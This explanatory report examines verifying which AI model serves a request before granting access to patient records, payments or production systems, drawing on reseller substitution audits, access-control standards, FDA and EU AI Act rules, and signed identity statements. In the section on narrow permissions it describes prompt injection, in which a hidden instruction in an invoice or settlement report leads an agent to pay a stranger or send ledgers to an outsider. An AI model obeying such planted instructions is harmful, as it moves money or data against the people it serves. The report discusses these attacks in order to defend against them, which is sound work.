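# Verified model identity as a condition of access to sensitive data and consequential actions

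## What model identity means and why a name is not enough

Model identity means which AI model produces a given set of outputs. Organisations that let AI systems read sensitive records or take actions with real consequences usually approve a particular model after testing it. A hospital may let one model read patient records, and a bank may let one release payments up to a limit. Often another company runs the model, and if that company serves a different one, the test results no longer apply. An identity gate is an access rule that grants or refuses a permission based partly on evidence about which model is running, before any data leaves or any action happens. The relying party is the organisation or service that makes this decision and bears the loss if the claim about the model is false.

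### What sits behind an AI system's name

A large language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Inference software loads the weights onto hardware and computes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whoever runs that software also chooses the numerical precision of the arithmetic, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a purpose), a system prompt of standing instructions, and the sampling settings that control how random the choice of each token is. These choices and the inference software make up the serving configuration. Most customers reach a model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts a request and returns an output, and cannot see what happens in between.

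An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools and carries out the actions it requests. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens the file. An agent's operator can replace the model without changing anything else, and one model may be used in thousands of unrelated agents.

A login identifies the user, an access key identifies the operator (the company or person who runs the agent), and the agent may have its own account. All of these credentials can be genuine even when the wrong model is doing the work, because none of them depends on the model's weights. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for single instances, such as one user's chat session, and noted that a system like ChatGPT can run on more than one model.

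### Levels of identity

A claim about a model's identity must state how specific it is. The broadest level is the family, such as Llama 3.1. The next is the version, a single release within the family, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. The third is the exact weights, where every number is the same. This rules out a copy that somebody has trained further but still calls by its old name. The most specific level is the exact weights plus the serving configuration. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money, is part of the serving configuration. But it also changes the numbers, so a rule that requires exact weights has to reject a quantised file or list it separately.

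Two deployments can share a model family, version and weights but perform differently because different software runs them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open models under several inference programs, holding the weights, prompts, decoding settings, 16-bit precision and hardware constant. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 84.23% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under the reference software and 74.30% under Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

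That gap was not typical, as three other programs kept Llama within half a point of the reference score. With a smaller reasoning model, though, scores on the same test differed by 16.6 points between the best and worst programs, and changing only the program shifted the model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings that an operator can correct and partly to small numerical drift from speed optimisations. An organisation that approved a model because it resisted adversarial prompts in testing has some reason to care about the finest level of identity. If the approval rests on a licence condition or the developer's reputation, knowing the version may be enough.

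### The parts of an access decision

Access control has settled terms that can already be applied to a model. RAND's *Access Controls*, part of a guide to AI security, separates identification (who someone claims to be), authentication (checking the claim) and authorisation (deciding what they may do). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, breaks authorisation into parts. A subject asks to perform an operation, such as reading or deleting, on an object, such as a file. A policy sets the conditions, which may include environment conditions such as the time or the current threat level. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The two can be separate pieces of software on separate machines.

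The subject can be a program. Hu and colleagues add that a program must always act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation. This fits an AI agent well, because the agent makes requests on behalf of a clinician or a company.

Older systems kept a list of permitted people for each object, or attached permissions to job roles. Attribute-based access control instead checks properties of the subject, the object and the circumstances against a rule at each request. In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. The rule contains no individual's name, so a newly hired nurse practitioner gains access as soon as the hospital records her job and department.

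Such a rule can include model identity as one more attribute of the subject. There is a precedent for checking more than the person. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out an approach for US federal agencies in which an organisation authenticates and authorises both the subject and the device before a session starts, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network. A correct password may not be enough if it is typed on an unknown laptop. Checking the model extends this caution to another component that can be wrong even when the user is genuine.

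A model's identity is harder to trust than an older attribute such as a nurse's job title. The hospital's personnel office supplies the job title and gains nothing by falsifying it. The claim about the model often comes from a company that runs it or sells access to it, which may save money if the claim is false. Hu and colleagues allow for attributes of uneven quality. A system can rate its confidence in each attribute, based on the authority behind it, how recent it is and how often someone validates it, and use that rating in the access decision. A gate could then require both the approved model and identity evidence of a certain strength, such as a signature, a hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof or a test result.

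### One medical-records request, checked before and after

Suppose a cardiologist asks an agent at 8:40 to summarise a patient's record for a nine o'clock appointment. The subject is the agent, acting for the cardiologist. The object is the patient's cardiology record, the operation is reading, and the relevant circumstances include the appointment. The hospital's policy allows this if the cardiologist is treating the patient and the agent runs on a model version that the hospital has tested in the same configuration.

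With an identity gate, the records server (the enforcement point) withholds the record and passes the request to the hospital's policy service (the decision point). The policy service confirms the cardiologist's role and the appointment, then examines the evidence of the model's identity. If the evidence is good enough, the server releases the record and the agent sends its text to the model's endpoint. All of this has to finish in seconds. The gate can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, it treats the wrong model as the approved one, and the patient's history goes to a system that nobody at the hospital has assessed. In a false refusal, it turns away the approved model, and the cardiologist meets the patient without a summary. If false refusals happen every morning, staff will press for an exception or bypass the gate.

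Under a retrospective audit, the server answers the same request at 8:40 by releasing the record based on the cardiologist's role, and it logs the exchange. A month later, the hospital's compliance staff take several hundred logged outputs, send new test questions to the endpoint and compare both sets of answers with what the approved model produces. They can spend days on this and repeat any test that gives a doubtful result. If they conclude that another model was answering, the hospital can end the contract, demand deletion, tell the patients and have clinicians recheck the summaries, but it cannot take the record back.

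The two checks therefore need different error rates. An auditor who raises a false alarm loses some working hours to a second round of tests, so a fairly sensitive test with a noticeable rate of false alarms may be good enough. The same test run before every records request would turn clinicians away all day. A dishonest operator who knows that a check precedes access can also present the right model for the check and then route the record to another. An auditor, by contrast, can choose when to test and hide test questions among ordinary traffic. But an audit of the endpoint in November reveals little about which model answered in October unless the October logs contain usable evidence. Hospitals can run both checks and treat a failed audit as a reason to refuse the next request at the gate.

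### The advertised name as evidence

A customer normally names the model in the request, and the server may repeat the name in its reply. The name is just text, and Chan and colleagues point out that any attacker could mimic it. Asking the model to identify itself is no more reliable. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions such as "What is your model version?" from its tests because a system prompt can dictate the answer and replies to the same question are inconsistent across services.

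Even a correctly reported model name can refer to more than one configuration. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, which made it unusually agreeable, then reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, treat this as a failure of reference. They call a name stable over a context, such as a period of time or a set of users, only if it always leads to the same configuration within that context. They tested the most detailed identifier that OpenAI supplied, a field called system_fingerprint that should indicate the configuration behind each response. Over two months they sent an identical prompt with identical settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 values. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, including the names with a fixed release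 date.

OpenAI does not document exactly what the field means, so these counts do not show that the weights changed. Many of the values may reflect different hardware or routine software updates. The field would still be a poor basis for granting access. The most common value for each name appeared in between 7.2% and 18.8% of responses, so a rule that accepted only that value would have refused the genuine service more than four times out of five.

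Intermediaries add to the doubt about which model is responding. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, services that offer many developers' models through one account. A classifier recognised 97% of responses from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Among the gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. An intermediate share could mean that a gateway sends only some requests to the advertised model, but the gateways' internal routing is hidden and the measurements cannot establish the cause.

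The most detailed evidence on resale comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They looked for unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to proprietary models with their own credentials, bypass the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where requests go. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and peer-reviewed venues had already accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services.

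The team chose three popular services from these and tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. Their main tool was a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with stored answers from known models and reports the nearest match. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one being sold. Three more matched the right name, but at an unusually large distance from the official reference.

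| Model on sale | Nearest match in the fingerprint test | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

*The eleven failed endpoints in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.*

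Only four of the eleven mismatches involved a different developer. In the other seven, the match was another model from the same developer, sometimes newer or larger than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The seriousness of the 45.83% mismatch rate therefore depends on whether a customer needs the exact model or only a model from the same developer.

A fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof, as Zhang and colleagues say. For example, the two GPT-5 endpoints both matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, a much smaller drop than one would expect from a model of that size. Both also failed a separate statistical comparison with official outputs. There is fairly good evidence that these endpoints differed from the official service, but much weaker evidence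 that they ran GLM-4-9B, because a test that reports the nearest known model returns a match even when the true model is missing from its collection.

In the audit, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints passed the fingerprint test as Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning allowance cut or switched off to save money. If so, a gate that checked only the version would have admitted all three, and a clinician relying on them would have received far less accurate answers than the hospital saw in testing.

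Substitution also doesn't always cause a noticeable drop in performance. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, so the team ran Qwen2.5-7B separately. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.33%, against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini. On graduate-level science questions, however, it scored 42.93% against 44.61%, so a customer who checked quality with those questions would have noticed little difference.

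None of these rates applies to official providers. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, used the developers' own endpoints as the baseline, and declined to extend their results even to the 14 resellers they had not tested.

### Who misstates identity, and why

A provider that runs its own models has a financial motive to substitute smaller or quantised ones, which are much cheaper to run, and according to *One Token Is Enough*, the risk of detection has so far been low. The evidence above, though, points mostly to ordinary maintenance. Ristea and Mavroudis list safety fixes, capacity management, staged releases and trials on a subset of users, all of which can change what users get under the same model name without any intent to deceive.

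Resellers earn the difference between what a customer pays and what the request costs them. In the audit, one service charged the full official price for a GPT-5 endpoint that matched the small open model. Another charged 9% above the official rate for the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched Qwen. Across the 24 endpoints, a small sample, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost.

Routers, which choose a host or a model for each request, may switch to a cheaper or faster option without disclosing the change. A router that passes requests to several hosts can also misidentify a model unintentionally, because it repeats the name each host supplied, and those hosts may quantise the same model differently.

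The published audits leave out the agent's operator, which may be the most important party for an identity gate. A false model name harms the customer in the reseller market, but at a gate it can get the operator requesting access records or powers that its actual model would not be granted. The operator might want to avoid paying for the approved model or to use one that refuses fewer requests. It might also have changed models and forgotten to update a settings file. The gate should refuse access in either case. The motive matters afterwards, when the hospital decides whether to correct a record or end a contract.

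## Choosing which data, actions and regulated uses depend on the model

An identity gate costs money to run and sometimes blocks the approved model, so it is worth building only where a wrong model could do more damage than the right one. Many of an agent's permissions don't meet that condition. For example, an agent that tells families a hospital's visiting hours can run on almost any competent model.

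### Four questions for each permission

The organisation starts by listing the agent's permissions, each as one operation on one kind of resource, such as reading cardiology records or paying an invoice. Broader entries hide important differences. "Access to the finance system", for example, covers both reading a ledger and sending money. For each entry, the organisation asks four questions:

1. What does it know about the approved model that it does not know about other models?
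2. What could a wrong model do with this permission?
3. Is the harm reversible, and would anybody notice it in time?
4. Which level of identity does the approval cover?

The answer to the first question may be a test result, a contract term or a regulator's approval. A test result applies to the model and settings tested. A developer can tie the result to a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, so that a later check can show whether the weights in use are the ones tested. A contract binds a company, and its terms on who may hold the data may apply to every model that company runs. A regulator's approval covers whatever the regulator reviewed, which can be a whole product that includes the model. Some organisations find that they have none of these and chose the model because staff liked it. A gate would then only enforce that preference, and the money would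 be better spent on testing.

A model other than the approved one may be weaker, more likely to obey hidden instructions, or deliberately trained to cause harm. The organisation should compare the harm each model could cause with the same permission. If the approved model would cause the same harm about as often, verifying the model's identity adds little protection.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed rating medical AI software by how independently it acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A program that reports a risk score for a future heart problem ranks low on independence, while one that directs a patient to emergency care ranks higher. Similarly, a model that drafts a payment for somebody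 to approve needs less scrutiny than one that sends the money itself.

The answer to the third question determines whether to use a gate or a retrospective audit. If a team can restore the earlier state and would notice the error within hours, it can log which model was running and check later. If the harm is permanent, as when a medical history reaches the wrong people, only a gate can prevent it. An audit also has to finish while the error can still be reversed. A company may be able to recall a bank transfer for a day or two, so an audit that takes a month will be too late to get the money back.

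The gate should check the model's identity in as much detail as the organisation used when approving it. If a hospital tested one set of weights at 16-bit precision, a gate that checks only the model family will admit models that the hospital has not tested. But a gate that accepts only one exact configuration will reject the genuine model after every routine software update, even if the approval never depended on that software. Most organisations will therefore want a list of accepted configurations, and will have to repeat the test before adding to it.

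An organisation with thousands of databases cannot decide separately for each one whether access should depend on the model, but it can group them by sensitivity. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes an agent gateway for regulated industries that uses an old military scheme of this kind. Every program and every piece of data carries a label with a rank, ℓ, and a set of compartments, C, which might be hospital departments. Label a dominates label b when ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(b) and C(b) ⊆ C(a), meaning that a's rank is at least as high as b's and a has all of b's compartments. A program may read data only if its label dominates the data's. It may write only to places whose labels dominate its own, which stops it from copying restricted information into an unrestricted file. An organisation could extend the scheme to models by giving a high rank only to models it has approved and identified.

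Labels like these work much better for secrets than for actions. Metere chose the scheme because unauthorised disclosure is the main risk in the deployments the gateway serves, and deferred a matching scheme for wrongful changes. A payment instruction may contain nothing secret and still empty an account, so deciding on permissions to act still requires the four questions.

### Patient records, payments and production systems

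The hospital handling the cardiologist's 8:40 request has a contract with the company that hosts the model, and has tested how accurately the model summarises records. If the request goes to a host without a contract, strangers receive the patient's history, and nobody can undo that. This harm depends on who runs the model, so the hospital should check the host's identity. If the approved host serves the wrong model, the record stays under the contract, but the summary may leave out an allergy. Staff can correct the summary until the cardiologist acts on it, perhaps twenty minutes later.

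To protect the summary, the hospital needs to verify the most specific level of identity, which covers both the weights and the serving configuration. A gate that checked only the version would have admitted the resellers' endpoints that passed as Gemini-2.5-flash but got most medical licensing questions wrong.

Payments call for a different level of verification. Suppose a company's finance agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The finance team tested it on genuine and forged invoices through the developer's hosted service, using a version with a fixed release date. A model other than the one tested might pay a forged invoice, pay a real one twice, or follow an instruction in an invoice to use a new bank account. The company can recall only some of these transfers.

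The team never saw the weights, so its approval covers the version as the developer served it during the test, along with settings the company controls, such as the system prompt. The gate can reasonably require that version. The developer can still change the configuration under the same name, so the team should repeat the forged-invoice test from time to time. Small payments to existing suppliers need no gate, because ordinary software can check the payee and the amount. The company can log the model version for a later audit.

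Suppose an engineering team lets an agent make changes to a production system, the live computers and software that serve an organisation's customers. The agent uses an open model that the team runs on its own machines and tested on a copy of the live system. The wrong model could be an old file that nobody replaced, or a copy that somebody has trained further. It could delete data or open a security hole. The team can reverse a bad setting in minutes, but it may never recover deleted data, and a security hole can go unnoticed for months.

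The gate should therefore require the exact weights before the agent deletes data or changes security settings. The team needs less outside evidence about the serving configuration than the hospital does, because it runs its own inference software and can keep that software fixed through its normal change procedures. If the agent only proposes a code change and an engineer reviews it before it goes live, logging the model version is enough.

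| Permission | Main basis for approval | Is the harm reversible? | Identity level needed | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a patient's record to a host | Contract with the host | No | None, but verify the host | Before |
| Use the model's summary in care | Hospital's accuracy test | Until a clinician acts on it | Weights plus serving configuration | Before |
| Pay an existing supplier a small sum | Limits on payee and amount | Usually | None; log the version | Afterwards |
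| Pay a new supplier or a large sum | Test with forged invoices | Sometimes | Version | Before |
| Propose a code change | Engineer's review | Yes | None; log the version | Afterwards |
| Delete live data or change security settings | Test on a copy of the system | Often not | Exact weights | Before |

*Identity levels for the three cases. A different basis for approval would change the level.*

### The argument for narrow permissions instead

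A correctly identified model can still make mistakes, and text it reads can mislead it. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can act as an instruction. Engineers call this prompt injection. If the approved model follows a hidden request to pay a stranger, every identity check will still pass, because the payment did come from the approved model. Critics of identity checks can reasonably conclude that an organisation should limit what an agent may do, whichever model runs it.

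Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, sets out a detailed design along these lines. Silverlock argues that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, whereas a smaller set of permissions leaves less to decide. Someone defines a template once for each kind of task. A template for reconciling accounts might allow the agent to read three tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the access software finds the permissions shared by the template, the person who started the task and the agent service, then applies the data owners' own rules. The resulting permissions are the ceiling for that task. Software outside the model denies any action they don't include, and the agent's credential expires when the task ends.

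Permissions can also shrink while the task runs. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to a messaging channel. When the agent asks for protected data, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to outside support, but leaves the finance channel open. The system withholds the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits, and blocks it if any fails to confirm. If the settlement report contains a hidden instruction to send the ledgers to an outsider, the agent no longer has a connection for sending them.

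None of this depends on which model is running. Silverlock's credential identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task. An identity gate could even make matters worse if staff grant wider permissions because the check has passed. It also takes money and engineering time that could go into narrowing permissions.

Much of this is right, so an organisation should narrow the permission before asking what a wrong model could do with it. Knowing the model's identity adds information if some models would still cause more harm than others within those limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 50 forged invoices a year, each for €1,000. In tests, the approved model paid 2% of forged invoices and a cheaper model paid 20%. An unnoticed switch to the cheaper model would then cost the company 50 × €1,000 × (0.20 − 0.02), or €9,000 a year. If the agent can pay only into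 bank accounts that staff have already confirmed, neither model can pay a forger, and the expected loss from a switch falls to almost nothing. The company would then have little reason to pay for an identity check.

Limits on tables, destinations and time are less useful for the medical summary, because they do not make it accurate. The model has to read the patient's record to write the summary, and the harm comes from a text that the hospital wants. Silverlock acknowledges that the shrinking permissions do not prove every permitted output safe. The model and its configuration can matter even for defence against prompt injection, as Pape and colleagues' comparison of inference programs suggests. In its concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, NIST also asks for comments on controls against prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov.

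The objection holds wherever an organisation can narrow a permission until no model could do much damage with it, as with small payments to known suppliers or code changes that an engineer reviews properly. It also holds if the organisation has no evidence that its approved model behaves better than the alternatives. Verified identity doesn't justify broad access either, since a well-tested model with unlimited power to send money is still dangerous.

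Even an organisation that relies on narrow permissions should log the model's version. Silverlock's recommended log entry includes the task, the person, the operation and the outcome, but not the model. The name an endpoint reports is weak evidence of which model ran, but it would help an auditor find the affected actions if the organisation later learned that it had used a faulty version.

### Approved versions of medical devices in the United States

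Regulated organisations have less freedom to choose, because a regulator may already have decided what it approves and which changes need a new approval. For example, the FDA authorises a medical device, of which the AI model is one component. Software that supports a clinician's judgement can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, depending partly on whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

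A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain approval for some of these changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, including the results the changed device must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

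The FDA authorises the device and the plan together, and its letter of authorisation gives the plan's title and version number. If the manufacturer makes a change described in the plan and follows the agreed procedure, it needs no new application and only has to document the change in its quality system. If the new version produced by such a change fails one of the agreed tests, the manufacturer will probably have to apply again before using it. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, so a significant one is likely to need a new application. The same is generally true of changes to the plan itself.

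The guidance is not binding, but a statute backs it. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device "adulterated and misbranded", a legal status that can lead to seizure or a court order.

When a device relies on another company's language model and that company replaces the model, the device manufacturer can use its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) only if the plan described this change. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a future model is hard to describe in that way before anyone has seen it. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using these plans.

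The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers changes that outside developers make to models used by device manufacturers. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering requirements ranging from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to models they do not control. It suggests a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give the agency confidential information, which manufacturers could refer to in their own applications.

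The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch a gradual fall in accuracy before it affects many patients but, like a retrospective audit, it comes too late for patients the device has already harmed.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. The agency set a comment deadline of October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

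For now, the change control guidance recommends documents, tests and a procedure, but not proof of which model is running each time a clinician uses the device. A technical check could still help the manufacturer notice that its supplier has changed something. The FDA also recommends that the labelling state that a device has an authorised plan, describe the changes made under it and explain how users will learn of them, for example through a version history. A hospital can compare such a history with the version its device reports.

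### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. None of the three agents above is automatically high-risk. A bank's payment agent, for instance, does not decide who gets a loan.

The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment covers the whole AI system for a stated purpose, so the model is again only part of what receives approval.

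Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal text with the July 2026 changes. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

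A new model therefore does not always need a new assessment. If the provider of a credit-scoring system planned for a replacement model in the original assessment, it can switch without a new one. An unplanned replacement needs a new assessment if it affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate than the Act requires. If a bank keeps exactly the same weights but starts using its credit system to screen job applicants, it has changed the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, even though every check of the model's identity would pass.

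Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a possible substantial modification. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider's technical documentation must also state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. But the Act does not require every log entry to contain the model's version or hash, or anyone to verify the model before each use. A provider could therefore meet the logging duty and still leave an auditor unable to tell which model answered on a given day. Organisations that want that information should ask for it in the contract.

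The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites, in its opening recitals, late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. An organisation that buys a high-risk system in late 2026 still has time to ask the provider which model changes the assessment will cover.

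### Bans on named models and rules on health data

Some government rules ban a particular developer's products. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Direction 001-2025, which ordered government bodies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices and to prevent new use. An agency can do much of this by deleting apps and blocking network addresses.

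Those steps do not reveal what runs behind another company's endpoint. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so other companies can host them or train them further and sell them under new names. An agency could also receive a barred model unknowingly if a reseller substitutes it for the one advertised. Enforcing this kind of ban usually requires checking only the model family, the broadest level of identity, but the agency needs evidence that a model does not belong to the barred family. A technical check can't settle whether a model that another company hosts or has trained further counts as a DeepSeek product, because that depends on how the government interprets its own rule.

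HIPAA, the US law on health information, mainly regulates organisations and their access to data. A hospital must have a suitable contract with any outside company that handles patient data on its behalf. Metere argues that many cloud AI services conflict with this duty, because their terms typically allow the provider to retain the data and, unless the contract rules it out, to train on it.

The long-standing provisions of HIPAA's Security Rule require a hospital to limit access to electronic patient data to authorized people and software programs. The hospital must also verify that a person or entity seeking access is who or what it claims to be, and record and examine activity in systems that hold the data. An AI agent is a software program, so the hospital must manage its access. The hospital must also reassess its security when its operations change, and a new model may be such a change.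 But these provisions do not mention model versions or weights.

A host that replaces the model but keeps the data under the same contract does not necessarily breach HIPAA, even if the summaries get worse. But there may be a breach if a router sends records to a second company that has no contract covering patient data, even if that company runs the approved weights. The hospital needs to check the host to meet its legal duty, and the model to protect the accuracy of the summaries.

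Strong technical controls do not amount to legal compliance. Metere's gateway can require signed software modules and verified connections, and it keeps a log that reveals tampering. But Metere says the gateway is not a compliance certification, and that the organisation using it remains responsible for its own hardware, certified facilities and approval by an assessor.

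## Signed statements of identity

A signed statement is a short file that names the model and carries a digital signature from someone the relying party trusts. Of the kinds of evidence stronger than an advertised name, it requires the least effort. The issuer signs the file by running it through a calculation that uses a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The check takes a fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary computer, and it fails if a single character of the file has changed or if somebody signed with a different key.

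### From issue to revocation

Suppose the hospital wants a signed statement of identity before it releases the cardiologist's record at 8:40. The company that hosts the model issues one by signing a file that contains the agent's identifier, the model version, an expiry date and the agent's public key. The statement's reliability depends on the issuer's knowledge and honesty. A developer that hosts its own model can look up what its servers have loaded, but a reseller may know only what its supplier told it.

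The agent then presents the statement with its request. Many agents today authenticate with bearer tokens, secret strings that work for anyone who holds them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls these the worst kind of credential because they are easy to copy and usually grant too much access. It proposes keeping an agent's private keys in hardware. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of agent identity standards, describes proof-of-possession tokens, which require the agent to sign every request with its private key. The signature covers the address, the time and a single-use random number, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

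The harness or the server it runs on holds the key, because a model's weights cannot keep a key secret. Proof of possession therefore prevents someone who steals only the signed statement from using it, but it does not prevent an operator from swapping the model.

The hospital's policy service checks the signature with a public key it already trusts. Often that key belongs to a root authority, and the service follows a chain of signatures from the root to the host's key and then to the statement. The service must then compare the model version in the statement with the hospital's approved list. The signature check doesn't include that comparison, so somebody has to write it into the access rule.

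An issuer that learns a statement is wrong can revoke it before it expires, usually by adding its serial number to a public list. This works only if the policy service checks the list. If an operator changes the model without telling the issuer, the issuer has no reason to revoke the old statement, so it stays valid until it expires. Short lifetimes limit how long an outdated statement can be used.

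A valid signature proves that someone with the issuer's key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the statement was true when it was signed, that it is still true, or that the named model will write the cardiologist's summary.

Signature checks also fail differently from statistical tests. The same valid statement passes every time, so false refusals come from administrative mistakes, such as an expired certificate, which staff can fix. False acceptances come from untrue or outdated statements, and repeating the check will not expose them. A signature is more useful in a later audit that has other evidence of which model ran. If the hospital shows that another model was answering, the host will find it hard to deny that it signed the claim.

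### IDs for AI systems

Chan and colleagues (2024) describe an ID as an identifier plus a set of attributes, attached to one instance of an AI system, such as a chat session. They chose instances because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example after an attacker hijacks one. A service could use the ID to block the hijacked session and report it to the deployer, the company that runs the system.

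The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The system part should change when the underlying model changes, and a further-trained version should get its own identifier with a link to the original. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including as attributes a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. If an agent started several others to make scam calls, investigators could use these IDs to trace them back to it.

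Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on such an ID:

- **Tampering:** an attacker changes the ID on its way to the service. TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, already prevents this.
- **ID spoofing:** an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted deployer. The deployer's digital signature prevents this, since the attacker lacks its private key.
- **Instance spoofing:** an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different instance. The deployer can prevent this by binding the ID to each output, as C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content come from, does with its signed statements.

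Instance spoofing is the closest of these to model substitution. If the host signs each output together with the ID, an outsider cannot reuse the ID for another model's text. But the host can still send the request to a cheaper model and sign that model's answer. Chan and colleagues say that a service must also trust the ID's author, but their proposal does not cover how to establish that trust.

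The proposal also separates verifiability from accuracy, since an honest author can sign a statement that is wrong. OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 but had not updated the system card since the first release. An ID that linked to that card could have passed every check and still described an older model. The proposal suggests regular audits of the attributes and warns against treating an ID as the only evidence when investigating an incident.

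Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. They advise services to keep admitting systems without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests each can make. A strict ID requirement could shut out people who run models on their own computers, or force them to use a commercial deployer. IDs also create privacy risks, because services could use them to track a user's agent across sites.

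A rate limit works well if each request can do only a little damage, as with posts to a discussion forum. It is much less useful for patient records, where a single request can disclose a whole medical history. The proposal also allows firmer rules for some services, such as requiring an ID before an AI system can use a telephone network. A hospital could reasonably let unidentified agents read its visiting hours at a limited rate and refuse them patient records.

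### Tying a user's authority to an agent

The hospital can learn something about the agent from an ID, but not whether the cardiologist asked it to read the record. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove such requests with two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, as when a calendar app reads an airline booking. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is.

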